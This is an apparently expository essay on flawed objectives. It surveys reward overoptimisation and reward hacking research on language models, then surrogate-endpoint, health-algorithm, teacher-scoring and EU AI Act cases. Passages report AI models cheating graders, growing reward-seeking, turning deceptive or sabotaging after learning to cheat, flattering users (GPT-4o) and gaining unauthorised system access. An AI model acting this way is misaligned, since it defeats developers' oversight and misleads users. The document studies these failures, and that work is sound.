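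Nine cases are too few to rank the flaws with confidence. Wrong weights are plausibly the mildest, because a reward with wrong weights still includes everything people want.

In four of the five cases the fall was sudden. One case was a traffic simulation that rewarded average speed, as Laidlaw and colleagues' later simulation did. A self-driving car controlled by a smaller network merged from the ramp, which slowed the other cars a little, but one controlled by a larger network stopped on the ramp. A developer who tested only the smaller networks would have had no warning of this.

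Strengthening the optimiser in other ways had similar effects. Cars that could adjust their acceleration more finely earned about the same proxy reward but a lower true reward. In Riverraid, when the proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew, but it rose and then fell with longer training.

A stronger optimiser sometimes did better on the true objective even when trained on a flawed one. Another Riverraid reward encouraged the agent to survive while shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game's score. Larger networks generally flew better, survived much longer and collected more points by passing checkpoints.

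Pan and colleagues chose these rewards in order to study failure, so five in nine doesn't estimate how often real objectives fail. They also decided what counted as the true reward. In the epidemic simulation, a larger network imposed restrictions earlier and so kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Some people would call this the better policy, but it did worse on the true reward because that reward also counted the political damage of acting before the public could see a reason to.

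### A curve with a peak

Measuring the harm at many levels of optimisation would take a huge number of human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large reward model, called the gold standard, in place of people. It chose the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and smaller reward models, called proxies, were trained to predict its choices. The researchers then optimised language models against a proxy and used the gold standard to score the answers.

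They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. Let d be the distance that the model's behaviour has moved from where it started (the square root of the KL measure in OpenAI's flipped-sign project). The gold-standard score, R, which starts at 0, closely followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

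reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how fast the answers improve at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's flaws cancel the improvement. Under best-of-n, the score changes at a rate of α − 2βd per unit of distance d, so it peaks at d = α/(2β).

If α is 1 and β is 0.25, R peaks at d = 2, where R = 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. For best-of-n, d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, so reaching d = 2 takes about 147 answers.

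| Answers to choose from, n | Distance, d | Gold-standard score, R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these invented values, choosing from ten answers brings most of the benefit, and choosing from 60,000 gives a worse result. The proxy score keeps rising down the table, so it doesn't show where the result peaks.

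The shape of the curve is better supported than that of most fitted curves. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found it predicted the results for up to 60,000.

A better proxy delays the harm. In the experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy's size increased. Halving β in the example to 0.125 would move the peak to d = 4 and double the best score to 2. More training data for the proxy also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

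Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy's flaws noticeably sooner. Both reached their best gold-standard score at almost the same distance from the starting model, and the gap between the proxy's score and the gold standard's was also almost the same. The larger model gained less from optimisation, but only because it wrote better answers to begin with. This counts against the claim that a more capable model always does more damage with the same flawed reward, though the comparison covers only two sizes.

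The result is also more consistent with Pan and colleagues' findings than it first seems. Their agents learned each task from scratch, and some larger networks discovered a strategy that smaller ones had not. Gao and colleagues' two models could already write, and neither could deliberately manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues expected that more capable models might one day do so, and warned that their curves could then stop holding. They attributed most of the fall after the peak to proxies failing on unfamiliar answers, and compared it to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about what a proxy leaves out.

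Collecting fresh judgements during training might push the peak further out. If developers train a new proxy k times, the formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra term, βd ln k, which is about 1.4 when β is 0.25, d is 4 and k is 4. This is a calculation rather than an experimental result, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round. Retraining the proxy also requires a trusted judge to supply new comparisons. In these experiments that judge was itself a model, so the results don't cover the difference between what people rate highly and what they want.

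The curve for reinforcement learning also appears in methods that train directly on people's choices without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that this curve fitted about twice as well as a simple quadratic one, with GPT-4's preferences as the trusted measure. It also found that smaller models relied more on crude features such as answer length, so a weak optimiser can exploit an obvious flaw more than a strong one does.

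### From accidents to deliberate cheating

The 2025 essay *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that recent models now engage in the kind of manipulation Gao and colleagues left out. Older systems mostly found flaws by chance, while recent ones often reason about how people will evaluate them and then choose to exploit the test. The essay suggests two causes. Reinforcement learning may reward persistence, unlikely approaches and attention to the grader, and models may now be able to cheat in ways that were previously too hard for them. The second cause resembles the sudden changes in Pan and colleagues' simulations.

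Some exploitation doesn't require such reasoning. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), models had to work out a logical rule from examples. The checker tested only whether an answer gave the right result for each example, so a list of the examples with their correct labels also passed. Models trained by reinforcement learning stopped looking for the rule and produced such lists.

Rates of detected cheating have both risen and fallen. METR found that o3 tried to reward hack in 1 to 2 per cent of its task attempts in 2025, a year before GPT-5.6 Sol set its record for detected cheating. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If so, cheating has fallen while ability has risen, and harm depends on how developers train a model as well as on its strength.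 A falling rate could also mean that evaluators are missing more cheating.

Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September Anthropic added that reward hacking in reinforcement learning becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and said it was working to fix or remove training environments that reward misbehaviour.

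### What a model learns from cheating

A flawed grader could also lead a model to misbehave outside the tasks being graded. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study in which they gave a model information about ways to cheat, either in training documents or in its instructions, and then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments that the company used in production. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. In other tests it also became deceptive, cooperated with malicious requests and sometimes tried to sabotage work, although nobody had rewarded it for these behaviours.

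Ordinary safety training, based on conversations, made the model behave well in conversations but not when it worked as an agent. Three other measures were effective: preventing the model from cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. With the last measure, called inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat but did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

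Inoculation prompting addresses the mismatch between what developers ask for and what they reward. A model rewarded for breaking its instructions may learn to disregard its developers in general. If the instructions permit the same act, the model doesn't learn this from the reward. The method limits what the model learns from a flawed grader, but it doesn't improve the grader or the objective. Later work suggests that it is only a partial remedy, because undesirable behaviour can still appear in some circumstances.

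The study started with a model prepared to cheat, so it is good evidence about what can follow from cheating but weak evidence about how often models start cheating. Attempts to repeat it have had mixed results. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reproduced part of the effect, including in a small open model, Olmo-7b. The highest overall rates of misbehaviour came in some of the runs where models had learned about cheating from documents.

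By contrast, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The model sometimes found new ways to cheat in unfamiliar environments, but it did not become more harmful in general. What a model has read about cheating may therefore affect what it learns when training rewards cheating.

### Measuring whether a model follows its grader

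Reward-seeking is a trained disposition to do whatever the model believes its grader will score highly. As long as the grader is right, a reward-seeking model behaves identically to a model disposed to do what its developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

The researchers changed what a model believed about its grader to see whether its behaviour would change too. They trained the model further on invented articles, memos and papers that presented the grader's preferences as fact. They did not simply put these preferences in the instructions because a capable model might recognise a test. The documents described what people and graders liked but never how AI systems behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

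Suppose that after reading such documents a model believes its grader likes double quotation marks in computer code, and starts to use them. It might be trying to please the grader, but it might also have inferred that users like double quotation marks. The researchers therefore trained two copies of the model. In the documents for the first, the grader preferred double marks and users preferred single ones. In the documents for the second, the preferences were the other way round. The measure was

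gap = (rate of double marks in the first copy) − (rate of double marks in the second copy)

If the first copy uses double marks 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows its users would have a negative gap. To average across tests, the researchers used a version of the gap based on odds, because a rate already close to 0 or 100 per cent can't go much lower or higher.

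They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more strongly with the grader, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. Choices between two other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on some tests and uncertain on others.

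The researchers also tried the method on honesty, which matters more than quotation marks. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't finish the task without it. In the documents, either the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table shows the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

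| What the model believed its grader rewarded | Early version | Late version |
|---|---|---|
| Finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. The late version kept its promise more often than the early one when it believed that the grader favoured honesty, so it had not simply become less honest. Its behaviour had come to depend much more on the grader. This makes a sound grader more effective and a flawed one more dangerous, so checking the grader becomes more valuable as training goes on.

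The researchers tested the method on models whose leanings they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models to cheat on coding tasks. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other. Redwood had independently judged that the first had picked up cheating more strongly. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), stresses that cheating and reward-seeking do not imply each other. A model can cheat out of a narrow habit without considering its grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as good behaviour scores well.

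The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run of one model, mostly on short tasks. Results from Anthropic's models are consistent with this but less direct. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader that neither the task nor the model's written reasoning had mentioned. These signs do not establish that the model wanted to please the grader.

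### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning could make a model attend to its grader because doing so works in almost every training environment. Researchers from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research have begun to express such arguments mathematically. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common in a model. A trait can be any tendency, such as checking one's work or flattering the user. The framework predicts that if total computing stays fixed, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

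An invented example, much simpler than that framework, illustrates the idea. Suppose a model can earn reward in each environment either through a habit that works only there or by working out what the grader rewards, which works in every environment. This general strategy starts with a thousandth of the weight of each habit. Each training step takes place in one environment and multiplies the weight of whatever works there by 1.1.

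After 120 steps in one environment, the habit and the general strategy have grown by the same factor, so the general strategy still has a thousandth of the habit's weight. If developers spread the same 120 steps evenly over four environments, each habit grows for 30 steps and the general strategy for 120. The general strategy then ends with about five times the weight of each habit (0.001 × 1.1⁹⁰).

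*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a more careful toy model. Enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, however unlikely it is at the start. This depends on what is learned in one environment carrying over to the others. If it doesn't, a general strategy has to be learned separately in each environment and loses its advantage.

Each new field that developers add to reinforcement learning makes training more varied, which may strengthen a model's attention to graders in every field, including those where the graders are sound.

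But doing the task properly also works in many environments. If every grader were right, varied training would strengthen proper work just as much as pleasing the grader, but flawed graders give pleasing the grader an advantage. In the invented example, suppose one grader in twenty rewards bad work instead of good. Over 1,000 steps, proper work would earn reward 950 times and pleasing the grader 1,000 times. Those 50 extra rewards would multiply the weight of pleasing the grader relative to proper work by 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117. So the quality of training environments matters more as their number grows, because a small share of bad ones can influence how a model behaves in all the rest.

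### Models that did not become reward-seeking

On 4 December 2026 the blogger vigji reported in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* that an attempt to repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment on Olmo 3, an open model, did not reproduce the effect. Olmo 3 is unusually suitable for this kind of test because its developer has published versions from before and after its reinforcement learning.

The failure is hard to interpret. Reinforcement learning may affect Olmo differently from o3, or Olmo may have had too little of it. The method may also have failed to change what Olmo believed. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times to get reliable results, and they warned that a null result on a new model could reflect a poor set-up. Still, the prediction that reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking would mean little if every negative result could be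 explained away like this. Testing the method on versions of Olmo deliberately trained to please the grader would show whether it works on that model.

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, had trouble getting models to learn even simple cheating. For *Investigating reward hacking*, its researchers wrote about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploitable flaw in the graders, and put hints about the flaws in the problem descriptions. They then trained Qwen 3 models by reinforcement learning in many ways. Unless told to look for flaws, the models learned to cheat very slowly, if at all. In one typical run, the measured gap between the flawed and secure graders grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. Much of even that gap came from honest programs with bugs that the flawed grader had missed.

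The researchers next trained models directly on examples of 13 kinds of cheating and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for flaws, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each exploited about 35 per cent of them. When not asked, GPT-OSS still did so in about 25 per cent of cases, and Qwen in fewer than 5 per cent. Since the two models were about equally able to cheat, strength alone can't explain how often they did so unprompted, at least among models of this size. These experiments are weaker evidence about the largest models, which have had far more reinforcement learning.

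### When developers choose the reward well

If training on a flawed reward can change a model's behaviour far from the original task, training on a good reward might do the same. In 2026 OpenAI trained models by reinforcement learning on realistic situations that called for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and willingness to accept correction. On most of more than 50 benchmarks of good behaviour, these models did better than models given the same amount of ordinary training.

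OpenAI did not publish its training data, so Samyani and Jozdien (*Beneficial Trait RL*, 2026) built their own. They trained GPT-OSS 20B for 100 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 prompts per step, or about 51,000 attempts in all. The model showed the desired traits in fields it had not trained on, did better on separate alignment tests, and better resisted prompts designed to make it play a harmful character. Two newer models improved much less. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their data may not have been good enough for these models, or that the models had less room to improve.

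GPT-OSS also learned to cheat readily in EleutherAI's experiments. Perhaps some models generalise more from whatever people reward, good or bad, though this is a guess from a handful of models. If it is right, flawed and well-chosen rewards would both affect those models most.

These results support the hopeful view, because they come from the same kind of training that produced the bad results. But a reward-seeking model that recognised an alignment test would also score well on it. To rule that out, researchers could repeat Højmark and colleagues' honesty test on models with and without the beneficial training. If the training changed more than the models' predictions of what graders reward, the trained models should keep their promises even when they predict that the grader will reward breaking them.

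### Pressure, size and the trained model's aims

The best-supported finding across these studies is that optimising a fixed, flawed proxy harder can help at first and then do harm. This happens in game-playing agents and in language models, under several training methods. The effect of model size is less consistent. A larger model did more damage in some of Pan and colleagues' simulations, less in others, and about the same in Gao and colleagues' experiments. Size seems to matter most when it lets a model exploit the flaw in a new way, which is hard to predict from tests on a smaller model.

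It is still unclear whether reinforcement learning turns models into reward-seekers. Reward-seeking rose clearly in one OpenAI training run, but training had no effect on it in Olmo. Models have also misbehaved more widely after cheating, but this is not inevitable, since it varied with how a model had learned about cheating and what its developers had told it was allowed.

These experiments give a reason to repeat validation whenever an optimiser gets stronger. They don't measure how common flawed objectives are, because in nearly all of them the researchers supplied the flaw or knew about it beforehand.

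## How well do markets, regulators and experts catch bad objectives?

Outside experiments, somebody has to discover that an objective is flawed. People who are not worried about the spread of powerful methods expect regulators, customers or outside experts to do it. In the cases below, discovering the flaw took from a few days to six years or more.

### Drugs that steadied the heartbeat

A drug trial that waits for patients to die or recover can take years, so researchers often measure a surrogate endpoint instead. This is a laboratory measurement or physical sign, commonly blood pressure, cholesterol or tumour size, that stands in for how patients feel, function or survive. Medicine has probably worked harder to check these proxies than any other field has to check its own.

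It learned partly from a disaster involving drugs for irregular heartbeats. Many people have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. Fleming and DeMets report in *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (1996) that these patients have almost four times the risk of dying from heart complications, so doctors expected suppressing the beats to save lives. Three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) suppressed the beats well, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved them for patients with severe or life-threatening irregularities. More than 200,000 Americans a year eventually took the drugs, although no trial had shown that they helped anyone live longer.

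The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, finally tested this in patients with mild symptoms or none. According to its *Preliminary report* (1989), doctors first gave 2,309 patients one of the drugs. The drug suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them, and only these patients were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. Everyone in the comparison had therefore already responded well by the surrogate measure. Over an average of ten months, 7.7 per cent of the patients on encainide or flecainide died (56 of 730), compared with 3.0 per cent on placebo (22 of 725). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The organisers stopped giving both drugs, and in 1992 they ended the test of the third, moricizine, because it also raised deaths.

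The regulator had approved flecainide in 1985, so the flaw lasted about four years in ordinary use. According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, safety data from 1980 and 1985 had already linked the drug to new rhythm disturbances, which is why the trial took place. Individual doctors could hardly have noticed the extra deaths, because a doctor with 20 of these already high-risk patients would expect one or two deaths in ten months with the drugs and perhaps one without them.

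### What makes a surrogate valid

The statistician Ross Prentice published a formal test for surrogates in the same year as the trial's first results. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, required that if a treatment has no effect on the surrogate, it has none on the true outcome either, and vice versa. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. In the version that the statistician Geert Molenberghs and a colleague later summarised, Z must affect both S and T, S must predict T, and

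f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S)

where f is the probability distribution of the outcome. The equation means that once you know a patient's surrogate, knowing which treatment the patient had tells you nothing more about the outcome. The treatment's whole effect has to pass through the surrogate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 8 per cent of patients with irregular heartbeats die, compared with 2 per cent of patients with steady ones. A drug given to the patients with irregular heartbeats steadies them all but kills 7 per cent by some other route. Their death rate then rises from 8 to 9 per cent, although the surrogate, heart rhythm, has improved in everyone. The surrogate fails because 2 per cent of patients with steady heartbeats die without the drug and 9 per cent die with it. Irregular heartbeats were still linked to death, which is why Fleming and DeMets insist that a correlate is not automatically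 a surrogate.

Prentice also pointed out that a surrogate is valid only for particular treatments. Smoking habits might be a useful measure for comparing two education programmes meant to prevent lung cancer, but they would be useless for comparing two drugs with the same aim. Similarly, an objective validated for one optimiser may fail with another.

Even Prentice's test can mislead. Vance Berger's *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?* shows that when the condition in the equation is met, a treatment that changes the outcome must also change the surrogate, but a treatment that changes the surrogate may not change the outcome. The condition is also hard to check without a trial that measures the true outcome, and the surrogate was meant to avoid the expense of that trial.

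Fleming and DeMets list other failures. The heart drug milrinone improved exercise tolerance, but 29 per cent of patients on it died, compared with 23 per cent on placebo. Some surrogates did predict patients' outcomes. Low-dose diuretics, for example, lowered blood pressure and also prevented strokes and heart attacks. The regulator was more cautious with another heart drug, flosequinan, approving it for its effect on exercise on condition that the maker complete a trial that counted deaths. Deaths rose, and the maker withdrew the drug.

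Commercial interests can work against this kind of checking. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* discusses the philosopher Bennett Holman's argument that the irregular-heartbeat episode was a case of massive bias by drug companies. Doctors may since have overcorrected. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that they wrongly extended the trial's result to kinds of heart disease that the trial didn't study.

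### Predicting cost in place of need

American hospitals and insurers run programmes that give patients with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. Places are scarce, so they use software to identify the patients with the greatest needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used piece of this software. Its developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

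The algorithm predicted cost well, and about equally well for Black and White patients. But the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, possibly because of factors such as poverty, distrust of doctors and discrimination. Black patients therefore had to be sicker to get the same score. At the score that led to automatic selection, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. In a simulation that removed this gap, the Black share of the patients selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

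In 2016, the Society of Actuaries had already compared ten of the most widely used programs, including this one, but it judged them by how well they predicted cost. A program that predicted cost perfectly would have received the top score, however badly it measured need.

Doctors reviewed patients with fairly high scores before enrolling them, but this second check corrected only a small part of the error. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with the same score would have given 18.3 per cent, and picking the sickest at each score would have given 26.9 per cent.

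The scores in the study go back to 2013, so the flaw lasted at least six years. Researchers found it because one hospital let them see the program's inputs, predictions and objective alongside patients' health records, which companies rarely allow.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the objective mattered by training three new predictors on the same data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the patients that each predictor placed in the top 3 per cent.

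| Trained to predict | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergencies and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The program's maker repeated the main analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. Once someone had found the fault, it was easy to fix and needed no new statistical technique. The fix still relies on an assumption hospitals had made from the start, that the sickest patients benefit most from extra care.

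### Scoring teachers

William Sanders was a statistician at the University of Tennessee who had worked on livestock breeding. Breeders estimate a bull's genetic merit from the milk yields of its daughters, after allowing for differences between herds. Sanders used similar statistics to estimate a teacher's effect, or "value added", from pupils' test scores over several years. But test scores are a less direct measure of what schools want than milk yield is of what breeders want, and teachers can raise scores by teaching to the test.

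The software company SAS later sold the method to schools, and Houston licensed it in 2011. Between 2010 and 2015, many states passed laws requiring teachers' evaluations to include objective measures such as test scores, according to Education Week (2017). Houston's version compared the progress of a teacher's pupils with the state average and divided the difference by its margin of error. A score below −2 put the teacher in the lowest of five groups. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective and judged principals partly on whether they met this goal.

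Houston's school district never audited its teachers' scores or paid anyone else to, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas noted in its *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017). SAS kept its program secret, and the teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores even with much better access than a teacher would have. When the district found a mistake in one teacher's score, it did not correct the score promptly. A correction meant paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, which might have changed every other teacher's score.

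The American Statistical Association warned in April 2014 that teachers' value-added scores usually measure correlation rather than causation, and that most studies find differences between teachers account for only 1 to 14 per cent of the variation in test scores. It added that this doesn't mean teachers have little effect. The association had no power over school districts, and Houston kept using the scores for another school year.

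The teachers' union sued in the same month. In 2017 the court let only one claim go forward, that teachers had no fair way to check whether SAS had calculated their scores correctly. It rejected the claim that the scores measured teaching too poorly to be a rational basis for decisions, ruling that the US constitution allows governments to use "blunt tools". The district settled that October, agreeing to stop using the method and to pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). So the lawsuit ended the use of the scores, but the court never decided whether they measured good teaching.

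The scores had some value. One of the union's own experts agreed that they correlated with teachers' effects on test results, and the economists Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Jonah Rockoff found in 2014 that pupils of high-scoring teachers earned more as adults. Adult earnings are the kind of independent outcome that validation needs, but the teachers in that study had worked when little depended on their scores. Teachers have more reason to drill pupils for the test when their jobs depend on the scores. The union also alleged, and the district denied, that Houston pressed supervisors to bring their classroom ratings into line with the scores. If it did, the district was undermining its only independent check on the scores.

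### A chatbot that flattered its users

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's own account of a much quicker failure. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, using several reward signals, including a new one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding flattery in check. The updated model praised users too much, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

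OpenAI had tested the model before release. The model did well on its standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured flattery. OpenAI also tried the model on a small group of users and judged the results partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It had trained the model partly to raise those ratings, so the trial could not show whether they were a good objective. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

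The update reached all users on Friday 25 April. Users complained, and by Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. The restoration took about a day.

The speed is encouraging, but it owed a lot to how obvious the flattery was. A slightly flattering model might have kept its good ratings for months. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI has since promised to test for flattery and to block releases based on testers' judgement, even when the numbers look good.

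### Programs that decide by predicting

The cost predictor is one of a larger class of programs that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future, then make a decision about that person based on the prediction. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) study this class in *Against Predictive Optimization*. They searched 387 reports, articles and web pages, found 47 possible examples and chose eight with serious consequences. The eight include the cost predictor, a program called COMPAS that courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial, and others for hiring, lending and child protection. They found seven recurring flaws.

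| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Extra help won't keep a student who is leaving because of a move to another city |
| The program predicts a stand-in | Re-arrest stands in for committing another crime |
| The training data come from somewhere else | A risk score went to places where violent reoffending was over ten times rarer than in its data |
| People's futures are hard to predict | A formula with two inputs did nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137 |
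| Errors fall unequally on different groups | Courts' risk scores wrongly label Black defendants high-risk more often |
| People can't effectively challenge the result | Dutch authorities wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud |
| People change their behaviour to suit the program | Defendants can guess which answers to a COMPAS questionnaire look best |

Wang and colleagues find some evidence of every flaw in every program, but for more than half of the 56 combinations of flaw and program, the evidence is only partial or circumstantial. They picked prominent programs, so their results don't show how common these flaws are in general.

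They argue that technical fixes can't remove the flaws. This seems too strong for the second flaw, since changing the cost predictor's objective removed most of its measured bias. The argument is more convincing for the first, because finding out whether a decision helps requires an experiment or careful causal analysis, and either one removes much of the saving that made prediction attractive. All four authors later returned to this problem with a larger group in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

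Wang and colleagues would make developers show that a program is not harmful before anyone uses it. Otherwise, critics would have to prove harm again and again, usually without access to the program. But judges and loan officers are biased and inconsistent too, and a strict rule might keep out programs that would do better. Wang and colleagues partly accept this objection, since they allow that a flawed program may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. Two of them, Narayanan and Kapoor, also expect slow adoption in safety-critical fields, as they write in "AI as Normal Technology". Yet hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within about five years of its release in 2017.

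The maker, Epic, had reported an accuracy of 0.76 to 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An outside study in 2021 measured 0.63. Epic stopped selling its one-size-fits-all version after that study and the press coverage that followed.

Experts sometimes catch a bad objective in advance. A proposal for allocating donated kidneys in the United States would have used a formula to favour the patients predicted to live longest after a transplant. It failed partly because patients would have had a better chance of a transplant if their kidneys gave out at a younger age, and so less reason to look after their kidneys.

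### Why some flaws last for years

| Case | Who bore the harm | Could they see it? | What exposed it | Time in use before exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Users | Yes, within hours | Complaints and the company's monitoring | About 3 days |
| Heart drugs | Patients | No, some deaths were expected anyway | A randomised trial that counted deaths | About 4 years |
| Sepsis program | Patients | No | An outside study of its accuracy | About 4 years |
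| Teacher scores | Teachers, perhaps pupils | Teachers saw their scores but couldn't check them | A lawsuit | About 3 years |
| Health-cost predictor | Patients it passed over | No, they didn't know what they had missed | Researchers with access to health records | At least 6 years |

Bad objectives were caught fastest where the people harmed could see the fault and the company risked losing them as customers. ChatGPT was such a case, and its users could also describe what was wrong in a sentence. Markets work much less well when the buyer is a hospital and the people harmed are its patients. The hospitals and insurers that bought the cost predictor wanted, at least in part, to reduce spending, and by that measure it worked.

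Victims also find only the flaws that hurt them. Houston's teachers sued because bad scores threatened their jobs. Pupils who spent the year practising for a test had no similar reason to complain, and many would not have known what else they could have been learning.

When victims couldn't see the harm, exposing it took an independent measure of the outcome and someone with a reason to look at it. The hospital in the cost study had recorded its patients' illnesses for years before researchers compared those records with the scores. An institution can have all the data it needs to check an objective and still not check it, particularly if a bad result would be embarrassing.

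The table leaves out undiscovered flaws, so it probably understates the problem. But it is also biased toward overstating it, because objectives that experts reject early, like the kidney formula, seldom attract as much attention as ones that fail in public.

### The EU AI Act and the missing purpose

A law can require a check before anyone is harmed. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does this for "high-risk" uses, which include sorting job applications, marking exams and assessing loans. Its main duties fall on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. These duties depend on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documents.

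Several of these duties come close to requiring validation. Before putting a high-risk system on the market, the provider must test it against metrics that are chosen in advance and suit the system's intended purpose. The provider must also record what it designed the system to optimise and what the data are supposed to measure. Under such rules, the maker of a system that uses predicted cost to stand for medical need would have to write down that assumption, and a reviewer could then question it. But the Act lets providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses, and a provider could still choose accuracy at predicting cost as its metric.

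A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose to test against, so the Act has separate rules for companies that make such models. These companies must document the model, summarise its training data and, for the most powerful models, assess and reduce large-scale risks. They don't have to show that the model is good at ranking job applicants, because they never offered it for that.

Under Article 25, a company that repurposes a general-purpose system for a high-risk use counts as the provider and takes over all of a provider's duties. This would apply, for example, to an employer that sets up a general chatbot to rank job applicants. The original supplier must then cooperate and hand over the necessary information, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

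This makes some sense, because the employer knows what it wants from new staff and can later see how they perform. But it knows little about how the developer trained the model. A small firm may not realise that it has taken on a provider's duties, and it may be able to afford the chatbot but not the tests. Suppliers have a reason to forbid high-risk uses in their terms, since this frees them from helping with the checks.

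None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 (Euronews, 2025), and the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the trade body Leaseurope. The delay was partly meant to ensure that companies first had the technical standards that translate the law into practical steps, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

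That is a fair reason, since without standards each company would have had to guess what counts as an adequate test. But firms are adopting AI in the meantime, and the Act largely exempts private companies' high-risk systems already in use when the rules begin, unless their design later changes significantly. An employer that starts ranking applicants with AI in 2026 may therefore never have to test its objective under these rules, though European laws on discrimination and data protection still apply.
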